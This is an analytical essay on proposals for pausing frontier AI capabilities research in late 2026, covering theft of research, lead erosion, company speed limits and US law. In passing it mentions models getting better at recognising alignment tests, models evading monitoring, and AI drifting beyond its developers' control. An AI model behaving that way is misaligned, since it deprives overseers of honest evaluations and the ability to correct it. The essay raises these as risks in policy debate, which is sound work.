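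Being able to stop also doesn't mean that anyone will. A US government could have every technical means of halting a project and still decide that the economic or military benefits were too great. And a halt only gives people time, which they still have to use to learn how to control superintelligence. The formula leaves out both how long that takes and what people lose while they wait for better AI.

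### How much time the US lead buys

A country that is ahead can stop for a while without falling behind. A developer with a six-month lead, for example, can spend almost six months on safety research and still be first. But if a rival steals its weights and methods on the day it stops, it loses all of that time.

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) thinks this would happen "at the worst possible moment". A thief gains most by stealing an AI system that can do the work of AI researchers, and the leading developers would most need time for safety when such a system exists. A smaller theft would reduce the lead by less. A rival that stole only the methods would still have to train a model, and one that stole only the weights would need enough chips to run many copies.

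Public estimates suggest the lead is short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

Both figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. The American developers have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. Distillation can also make a rival's models look closer to the American ones than its research is. The lead in research could therefore be longer than three to seven months, though nobody has published a good measurement of it.

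Even a much longer lead might be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". His group thinks a safe outcome therefore probably needs an international agreement. On this view, better security preserves the American lead of a few months but cannot extend it to the years required.

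A pause uses up the lead as well. Its cost depends on what stops, and the growth rates used earlier give a rough idea. Assume that physical compute grows fourfold a year for both countries, while algorithmic efficiency triples for the rival and stands still for the leader. The leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's grows 12-fold. The lead that disappears is then:

months of lead lost = months of halt × (log 3 ÷ log 12) ≈ 0.44 × months of halt

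| Length of halt | Lead lost | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 months | About 10 days | 3.3 months |
| 9 months | 4 months | None | 2 months |
| 12 months | 5.3 months | None | About 3 weeks |

If the United States stopped alone for the six to 12 months that Christiano thinks security might require, it could lose most or all of its lead. If it also halted larger training runs, as his Toronto wording implies, it would lose a full month of its lead for every month of the halt.

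These figures assume that the rival keeps finding methods at its old pace, but it might slow down, because some American advances reach rivals even without theft. If half of the rival's algorithmic progress, measured in doublings, came from American work, that half would stop during the halt. Nine months of halting would then shorten the lead by about two months instead of four. How much Chinese progress depends on American progress is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

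### The case from national security alone

Someone who thinks AI takeover is science fiction can still accept a version of Christiano's conclusion. If China can steal what American developers discover, American companies are paying for research that both countries can use, and faster research does not put the United States further ahead. This undercuts the developers' common argument that they must move fast to stay ahead of China. Harjas concludes that it makes no sense for America to let its developers advance the frontier until they can keep out state hackers, and Christiano's remark to Patel about national security suggests a similar view.

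This version doesn't depend on whether superintelligence would obey its makers, so it could appeal to officials who would ignore a warning about takeover. But it works only if the chance of theft is high. For example, the United States might have a six-month lead that a nine-month halt would reduce to two months. If the halt cuts the chance of a later theft to 10%, the United States would keep 1.8 months of its lead on average. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, halting preserves more of it on average than continuing only when the chance of theft without a halt is above 70%.

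That comparison treats every theft as equally bad. The theft of an AI system that could automate research would do far more damage than the theft of one of today's models, and a government might accept a shorter lead to avoid it. A theft could also happen during the halt, though the thief would get older methods. The national security case is strongest for someone who thinks that China can steal almost anything it wants and that AI will soon be decisive in a conflict between states.

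Once security was good enough, someone concerned only with China would want to develop AI as fast as possible, but Christiano would still fear an intelligence explosion that nobody knew how to control.

### Saving the pause for later

Much of the November debate began before Christiano's call, with the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander supports a global pause that would ideally last decades. He opposes the idea that companies and countries should stop alone and raise awareness, with no plan for what to do if everyone else keeps racing.

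If there is no global pause, Alexander wants the most safety-minded developers to stop together at the last possible moment and use their whole lead for alignment research. They can use that lead only once, and a month of pause then might achieve far more than a month now because AI close to superintelligence could help with the research.

Thomas Kwa of METR has given another reason to delay a pause. In an earlier exchange he argued that AI systems were getting better at research skills such as programming and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or good at covert sabotage, so there should be a period when they can greatly speed up safety research without being very dangerous. He said he might be wrong, because an early pause might have few drawbacks, or because safety research is harder to check and so might still need humans after AI had automated capabilities research.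 He also admitted that tests of alignment were poor, and METR has since found that newer models are better at recognizing such tests.

Christiano replies that the lead may be gone by then, which weakens Alexander's plan. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and AI on the brink of superintelligence would make safety research k times as productive as it is today. A six-month pause at that point would be worth 6k months of today's research. If there is an even chance that theft destroys the lead first, the late pause is worth 3k months on average, which is still better than a six-month pause now if k is more than 2. With a 90% chance of theft, k would have to be more than 10.

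So an even chance of theft does not defeat Alexander's argument if AI can multiply safety research several times over. But that is only true on average, since the developer is as likely to get no pause as a very productive one. Alexander's plan also requires developers to know when their systems are about to become dangerous and how far their rivals are behind them. If they wait a month too long, they may be relying on systems they can no longer control, and if they misjudge a rival's progress, they may have no lead to use for a pause.

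Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied to Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that people should prepare for that, and he considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable efforts to get developers to stop would probably help even without a global pause. He also thinks a developer needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

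Christiano's proposal avoids part of this dispute because he wants to use an early pause to make a later one possible. Stronger security would protect the lead that Alexander wants to save. The remaining disagreement is over what an early pause would sacrifice, since a developer that stopped now to improve its security would have a smaller lead to protect.

### Waiting until people understand

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the timing of a pause with Patel in late November, including why Erdil thinks it is too early for one. Patel subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

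A pause that few people understand would be fragile. Politicians could end it as soon as it became expensive, and developers could treat it as a formality. A halt might also delay the more capable models whose behavior would convince people. Recent experience gives this some support, because one alarming event did more to change researchers' minds than years of argument. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online post about a conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, describes how the Hugging Face hack changed the mood among AI researchers, who had sounded optimistic a few months before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally".

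But waiting for such events is safe only if one convinces people early enough and does limited damage. Kokotajlo told Patel that unless companies slow down substantially, misaligned AI will probably be in charge within a couple of years. And if AI caused the kind of confusion that Christiano described in Toronto, people might understand less as the danger grew.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks many of her colleagues in AI safety are too nervous about involving the public, whom they treat as a wild god with unpredictable powers. She does not think involving the public is very dangerous. If she is right, developers and researchers could explain what is at stake before a disaster makes it obvious. A pause could help them do so. Lifland and his colleagues want one as soon as possible, partly because it would show China that the United States was serious,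 which warnings from companies that keep building do not.

Erdil's position makes more sense given his own forecast, which probably leaves time for people to learn from less dangerous systems. Someone who shares Christiano's forecast cannot count on having that time. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo still agreed on more than he expected, including that society needs a sensible plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty.

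### Rivals that keep going

In *Three Points on AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Safety measures take money and time, so companies need a lead and some market power to adopt them. He also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, which leaves less reason to give up a lead now. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

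antra makes a more worrying version of the point. At present few companies outside the frontier do serious work on new architectures and training methods, because investors expect the leaders to get there first. If the leaders stopped, that work would become worth paying for. The researchers doing it might be harder to find and less careful. This would undo part of the benefit of cutting off a rival that depended on American advances, since the rival would now have more reason to make its own.

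Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers that a company can stop without promising to stay stopped. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one frontier developer halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if the others do not follow. The company would lose a limited part of its lead if the attempt failed, and would remove its rivals' main excuse for continuing if it succeeded.

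That would be harder than it sounds, because the company would need to decide how long to wait and what would count as others following. Irving himself doubts that companies are good at acting on ambiguous evidence about each other, so he does not think they would necessarily agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an ordinary one. Lifland's group has a similar plan for countries. The United States would pause and try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and even then would go as slowly as it could without losing.

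Neither plan removes Decker's problem, but both limit what the United States could lose. At the growth rates used above, a three-month trial halt of algorithmic progress would shorten a developer's lead by about 40 days. That is a serious loss for a developer three months ahead, but a modest one for a developer much further ahead.

### Improving security without a pause

Anthropic delayed a training run to work on security but did not stop its research, which amounts to another objection to a pause. If developers can fix their security while they continue their research, they don't have to give up any of their lead. Better models could also help by finding weaknesses before attackers do, as Cathedral's AI agents did at Anthropic.

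Whether this is good enough depends on whether the security is ready before superintelligence arrives. If security takes nine months, the middle of Christiano's range, and his one-in-three chance of superintelligence is spread evenly over the year, there is about a one-in-four chance that superintelligence arrives first. Spreading Erdil's 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion evenly over three years gives only 2.5% to 5% for the same nine months. Working on both at once looks reckless on Christiano's estimate but fairly reasonable on Erdil's. If security good enough to stop a determined state takes until 2028 or 2029, the risk is much higher on either view.

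If developers continue capabilities research before improving their security, they also create more methods that China might steal. Better security later cannot undo a theft. Constantin reports that this is why Christiano objects to work on easily stolen methods.

A pause might speed up the security work too. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano's advice as pausing algorithmic progress and concentrating on security and alignment. Staff who are not racing to finish the next model have more time for new procedures, and managers have less reason to grant exceptions to them. But a company that had stopped its most valuable research might treat protecting it as less urgent, unless it had to secure that research before restarting.

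### A pause that never ends

The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would end AI progress for a very long time. In wolajacy's view, progress depends on steadily cheaper computing and rapidly growing investment. Investment needs momentum, and investors lose confidence easily, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest in which only cheaper computing would drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

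antra thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to restart. Politicians would reward the companies and professions that gained from the halt, and everyone involved would foresee this, so developers would have a reason to cheat from the beginning. antra doubts that any limit on training new AI could last more than three or four years before someone broke it. A pause might then be permanent for those who obeyed the law and temporary for everyone else.

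Grace finds the fear of a permanent pause hard to understand. She compares people who hold it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people in the future will still want it and can decide to resume work on it. She also thinks it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much.

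Christiano's version of a pause avoids some of the problem, because companies that kept selling their models would still have revenue and something to offer investors. They could also help end the pause by working to meet his security condition. A pause that lasted until scientists had solved alignment would be much easier to extend indefinitely, because nobody knows what would count as a solution.

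Some of the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks never building superintelligence would be as bad as an AI takeover should accept a pause only if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than the chance that the pause never ends. Grace thinks a pause easily passes this test because a permanent one is so unlikely. Christiano sees losing control as the disaster that a pause should prevent. The test would be different for antra, who sees value in some futures where humans have lost control but life and many kinds of minds survive.

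## November and December 2026: what a pause would require of the companies, and how they answered

A developer that agreed with Christiano would still have to turn his proposal into instructions for its researchers and their AI agents. It could start from his wording on Patel's podcast, where he proposed that developers stop improving pre-training and reinforcement learning and carry on with everything else.

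### Deciding which projects stop

A pause would clearly require a team looking for a better network design to stop, while a team selling existing models to hospitals could carry on. Many projects are harder to classify because they improve training and do something else as well.

Suppose a team finds a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model the same skills in half as many attempts. This is algorithmic progress, since the same chips now provide twice as much training. The company could also use the method to teach a model to admit its mistakes, and its safety team may have invented it for that purpose. Or the method might have begun as a repair, when engineers fixed a grader that was rejecting some correct programs and found that models learned faster.

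The inventors' purpose is therefore a poor guide to what should stop. Christiano's argument suggests a better one, which is how much a rival would gain by stealing the result. A rival that stole this method could get twice as much from its reinforcement learning, whatever the inventors had in mind, so the project should stop. Applied to other work, the same test gives these results:

| Project | What a thief would gain | Decision |
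|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning method that halves the attempts needed | Twice as much training from the same chips | Stop |
| Repair of one faulty grader | Little, unless the thief's grader has the same fault | Continue |
| Test of whether a model hides its intentions | Little | Continue |
| Cheaper way to run a finished model | More copies from the same chips | Unclear |

It is hard to say whether finding cheaper ways to run a model counts as capabilities research. This work doesn't change how the model is trained, but a company that can run twice as many copies can also have twice as many AIs doing research.

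A company could make an exception and let its safety team use the new method, but only on small models. That would limit the method's effect inside the company, but someone could still steal the few pages that describe it.

The company also needs a date that separates existing methods from new ones. If a team finished small tests of a method in October but had not yet used it in a frontier model, managers could argue that the method was existing or new. The strictest rule would allow only methods that the company had already used in a finished frontier model. Even then, larger runs often need new settings to stay stable, so engineers could still make some improvements.

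### Agents, staff and chips

By mid-August, AI agents were putting in about three-quarters of the hours worked on OpenAI's research, though not necessarily doing three-quarters of the useful work. To pause capabilities research, the company would have to restrict the agents as well as instruct its employees, because an agent asked to make a training run cheaper may find a better method along the way. It would have to withdraw the agents' access to training code, limit the computing power they can use for experiments, and have someone check the logs.

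Researchers whose projects stopped could move to alignment, testing or products. Fewer of them could help with security, which needs different skills. Those who would rather invent training methods might leave for a competitor. This is one of the leaks the pause should prevent, so the company would have to give these researchers a reason to stay.

Chips are easier to reassign than people. Computing power that researchers had used for experiments could serve customers or go to safety research, as some of OpenAI's resources did when it paused frontier training in the summer.

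### A test for restarting

The company should write the security test before it pauses, while nobody yet knows who would benefit from a lenient one. If the aim is to keep out Chinese state hackers, RAND's third security level is too low. The test would have to cover research secrets as well as model weights. For example, the company could plant a document describing an invented training method and hire skilled attackers to try to steal it.

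Somebody outside the company, with access to its internal systems, should judge the result. Anthropic dismissed RAND's recent rating because the reviewers had no such access. A fixed date for reviewing progress would also help, since security against states could take longer than the six to 12 months Christiano suggested, and staff would want to know what happens if it does.

### Who could order a pause

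Executives can stop research much as they can stop any other project. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, set out how the company's executives should make decisions about models that might cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Internal safety advisers make recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. That version also required the company to halt further development if a model reached the highest level of danger, which included fully automated AI research, until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

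In September, Christiano described the committee's role as overseeing risk management and said he hoped to offer it expertise. The committee can also require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model, under terms that Delaware's attorney general published when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Stopping a release is less than Christiano wants, because a thief can also steal an unreleased model or an unpublished method. It is less clear whether the committee could order researchers to stop looking for better methods. The OpenAI Foundation's full board, on which Christiano has one vote, has a stronger but less precise power, since it appoints and can remove the company's directors.

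A board with the formal power to order a pause may also need the support of many of the company's researchers to make it last. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. This helps explain Christiano's remark that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

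Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to a board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, was set up to choose most of the board's members. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. That would make an expensive pause easier to defend to shareholders.

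### What an agreement between companies needs

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies as unable to risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. An agreement could change this if each company were confident that the others were keeping it.

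The companies would first need to agree on what counts as capabilities research. If one company counted the reinforcement learning method as safety work and another counted it as capabilities research, the first would gain an advantage by continuing to work on it, without technically breaking its word.

The companies would also need outside checks. A halt to research is harder to check than a halt to large training runs, because a team can test a new training method on far fewer chips. Inspectors would have to read code, agents' logs and records of computing use, and talk to staff. Anthropic allowed something close to this during METR's 11 weeks there. Each inspector would learn secrets worth stealing, so the checks could make the original problem slightly worse.

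Pretraining loss might provide another check. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, and developers can also predict the loss itself from the size of a run if their methods stay the same. If the loss of a company's next model were much lower than predicted, inspectors would have reason to ask what had changed. This check would not catch improvements to reinforcement learning.

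Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to improve their products looks like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions may not be enough of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

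A company that stops on its own avoids most of the antitrust risk because it makes no agreement with competitors. Companies that want to stop together could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, or ask Congress for an exemption. A legal requirement to stop would be even safer for them.

### Revenue and spending commitments

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue barely grew in October and November.

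Under Christiano's podcast proposal, both companies could still use the chips they have promised to buy. The main commercial danger is losing customers to a rival that releases something better. A pause that included the main rivals would remove much of that danger, though customers might still spend less if models improved more slowly than they expected.

Investors may also mind a short delay less than executives fear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. One morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year without new training methods.

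### The employees' request in July

Many people at the companies had already asked for help in slowing down. On 29 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* had asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

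The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. They came from nearly a dozen companies and included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement.

The signatories of the July statement asked for much less than a pause. They asked the government, not their employers, for the tools to slow down, which someone would still have to decide to use. They did not promise to stop anything themselves. Their request also covers only automated AI development, not human researchers who improve training methods. It does fit Christiano's argument in Toronto for slowing immediately because the infrastructure for slowing down later does not exist. But he would stop while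 people build it, whereas someone could sign the July statement and expect to keep going in the meantime.

By September some of the leaders sounded more worried. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a policy post that discussed the essay, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint they felt unable to adopt alone.

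### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive also changed his position that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

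Amodei went further on 30 November, two weeks after Christiano's interview appeared, but still rejected a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

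The second reason is a weak objection to Christiano's proposal, which would leave existing models on sale and delay later ones. The third is a real disagreement. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and Christiano is far less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Amodei's alternative is legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.

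A waiting period would avoid some of the difficulty of sorting projects. Lifland quotes Amodei's observation that AI already contributes to AI research in a "broad spectrum of activities", from writing code that filters data to, perhaps soon, building a successor without human involvement. A waiting period restricts only the newest model, so the team with the more efficient reinforcement learning method could keep working on that method with an older model or by hand. An inspector would still have to decide whether a given task counted as capabilities research, but only for one model and for a limited time.

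Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the offer. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that rapid self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude, in which case the 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

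The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Unlike a pause in Christiano's sense, this postponement has a minimum length but no published test for ending it, and research on better methods continues. Lifland's group estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that others copy its safety practices, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the practices that others copy are inadequate. A pause by Anthropic would test its influence, since its rivals would have to decide whether to pause too.

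### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls continuing to build smarter AI "imperative", but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

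They suggested perplexity as a shared measure of capability. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about text it has not seen. To calculate it, researchers record the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n words:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model is tested on a four-word phrase and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both measures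 rank models in the same order.

Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. As Kaplan summarizes it, each developer could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Companies that adopted the limits separately might face less legal risk than if they signed an agreement, though coordinated promises could still attract attention from competition authorities.

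Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would not weaken as pretraining methods improve, because a better method lowers perplexity just as a larger run does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, though the choice matters a great deal. If the limit were 0.05 below the loss of OpenAI's best current model, the company would reach it in about four months at the rate METR measured for 2026, or in more than two years at the earlier rate. Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that did not.

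Altman and Brockman say shared rules are needed so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They point out that OpenAI's pause in training and testing, which Constantin dates to September, came at "a real competitive cost".

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued on 4 December that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the figures behind the first, which is that loss misses what models learn through reinforcement learning:

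| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable of the two, and allowed o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse while it remained just as capable. In the four-word example, a developer could make the model spread some of its probability over thousands of unlikely words, so that each correct word got 1/4 instead of 1/2. The correct words could still be the model's first choices, but its perplexity would double from 2 to 4. The developer could undo the change after the test. Inspectors might notice this if they could see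 the training code, but not if they received only the final number.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Christiano also worries about reinforcement learning.

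Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would cover more of what matters, but most are harder to measure than loss, as METR found with the speedup in AI research.

Lorica also points to Anthropic's concern that developers held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models. A perplexity limit would therefore permit the research Christiano most wants to stop, as long as nobody used the results in a model that broke the limit. The unused methods would accumulate, and someone could steal them.

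### Whether the leaders answered the point about theft

Amodei came closest: Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights". He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. One frontier developer has therefore postponed a training run partly for the reason Christiano gave, though the announced minimum delay is much shorter than the time Christiano thinks the work needs. The delay also protects research secrets less than it protects model weights, because Anthropic's researchers are still producing new secrets.

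The waiting period could even give a thief an advantage. Someone who stole a new model on the first day of a 90-day wait could use it for AI research for three months before its owner was allowed to. That is about the gap between the best public American and Chinese models. The rule would be much safer if companies had to secure a model before they trained it.

OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether people can monitor what models do. A developer whose models were easy to steal could therefore pass that test, unless the safeguards it had to show included protection against theft. Kaplan's additional measures would not depend on security either.

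Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause was fear of authoritarian states. That reason also fails as a reply to Christiano unless Anthropic can protect what it discovers in the meantime, and in August the company said its security was not yet good enough.

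## November and December 2026: what a pause would require of governments, and where the United States and China stand

If the US government ordered every American developer to pause, a cautious company would not lose customers to a domestic rival by pausing, and the companies would not need an agreement that might break competition law. President Trump's administration has not claimed the power to give such an order, but in June 2026 it twice limited who could use a finished model.

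### What US officials can already do

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The testing is voluntary. The order does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. According to an analysis in Just Security, the courts would quickly block a mandatory system unless it was based on a new law or an existing statute, and Trump did not invoke a statute.

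Ten days later the administration turned to export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress, in practice it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the related Mythos model from public access. A June commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) cites research that casts doubt on whether the export rules cover AI models.

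The models were available again by mid-July. Another commentary from the Cato Institute (2026) then complained that officials had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and called the result a "licensing system in disguise". OpenAI complied without a formal order. RANE (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations that officials had vetted.

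Christiano would let developers sell their existing models but would stop some of their internal research. The measures of June 2026 instead kept finished models from customers, while developers could go on training new ones and looking for better methods.

Some older laws come closer to covering research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several that the United States could adapt. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company needs a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national. Officials could apply this rule to training methods, which would make leaks less likely but cut many foreign researchers off from their colleagues' work. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or use an invention,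 but only after someone has applied for a patent. A company with a secret method has no reason to apply. Neither law would stop a company from looking for new methods.

Officials could also help companies that chose to pause by vetting their staff, sharing what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, and promising not to bring a competition case against them. None of this requires a new licensing system, and some of the security Christiano wants may be impossible without government help.

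### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty".

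Unlike the June measures, the bill would apply inside companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it lists six "precursor" traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use, since the bill's sponsors announced in September that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that reading is right, the bill goes well beyond what Christiano asked for, because he would leave existing models on sale.

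The bill might also miss some of what he wants to stop. It defines the forbidden systems by what they can do, so a team could perhaps keep testing better training methods on small models that have none of the six traits. Whether the temporary pause would cover such a team depends on what counts as advanced AI development.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A narrower law would have to define it and specify how much help from AI makes research illegal.

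Congress could also start with a smaller measure, such as a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that such a period, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Little, unless the developer agrees to wait | Training and research |
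| Export controls on models | Use by foreigners and, in practice, public release | Training and research |
| Deemed-export rules | Sharing methods with foreign nationals without a license | The search for new methods |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits, and advanced development until rules exist | Development abroad, and perhaps small experiments |

### The objection that China would not pause

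The administration objects to a pause because every measure in the table applies mainly to American companies. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

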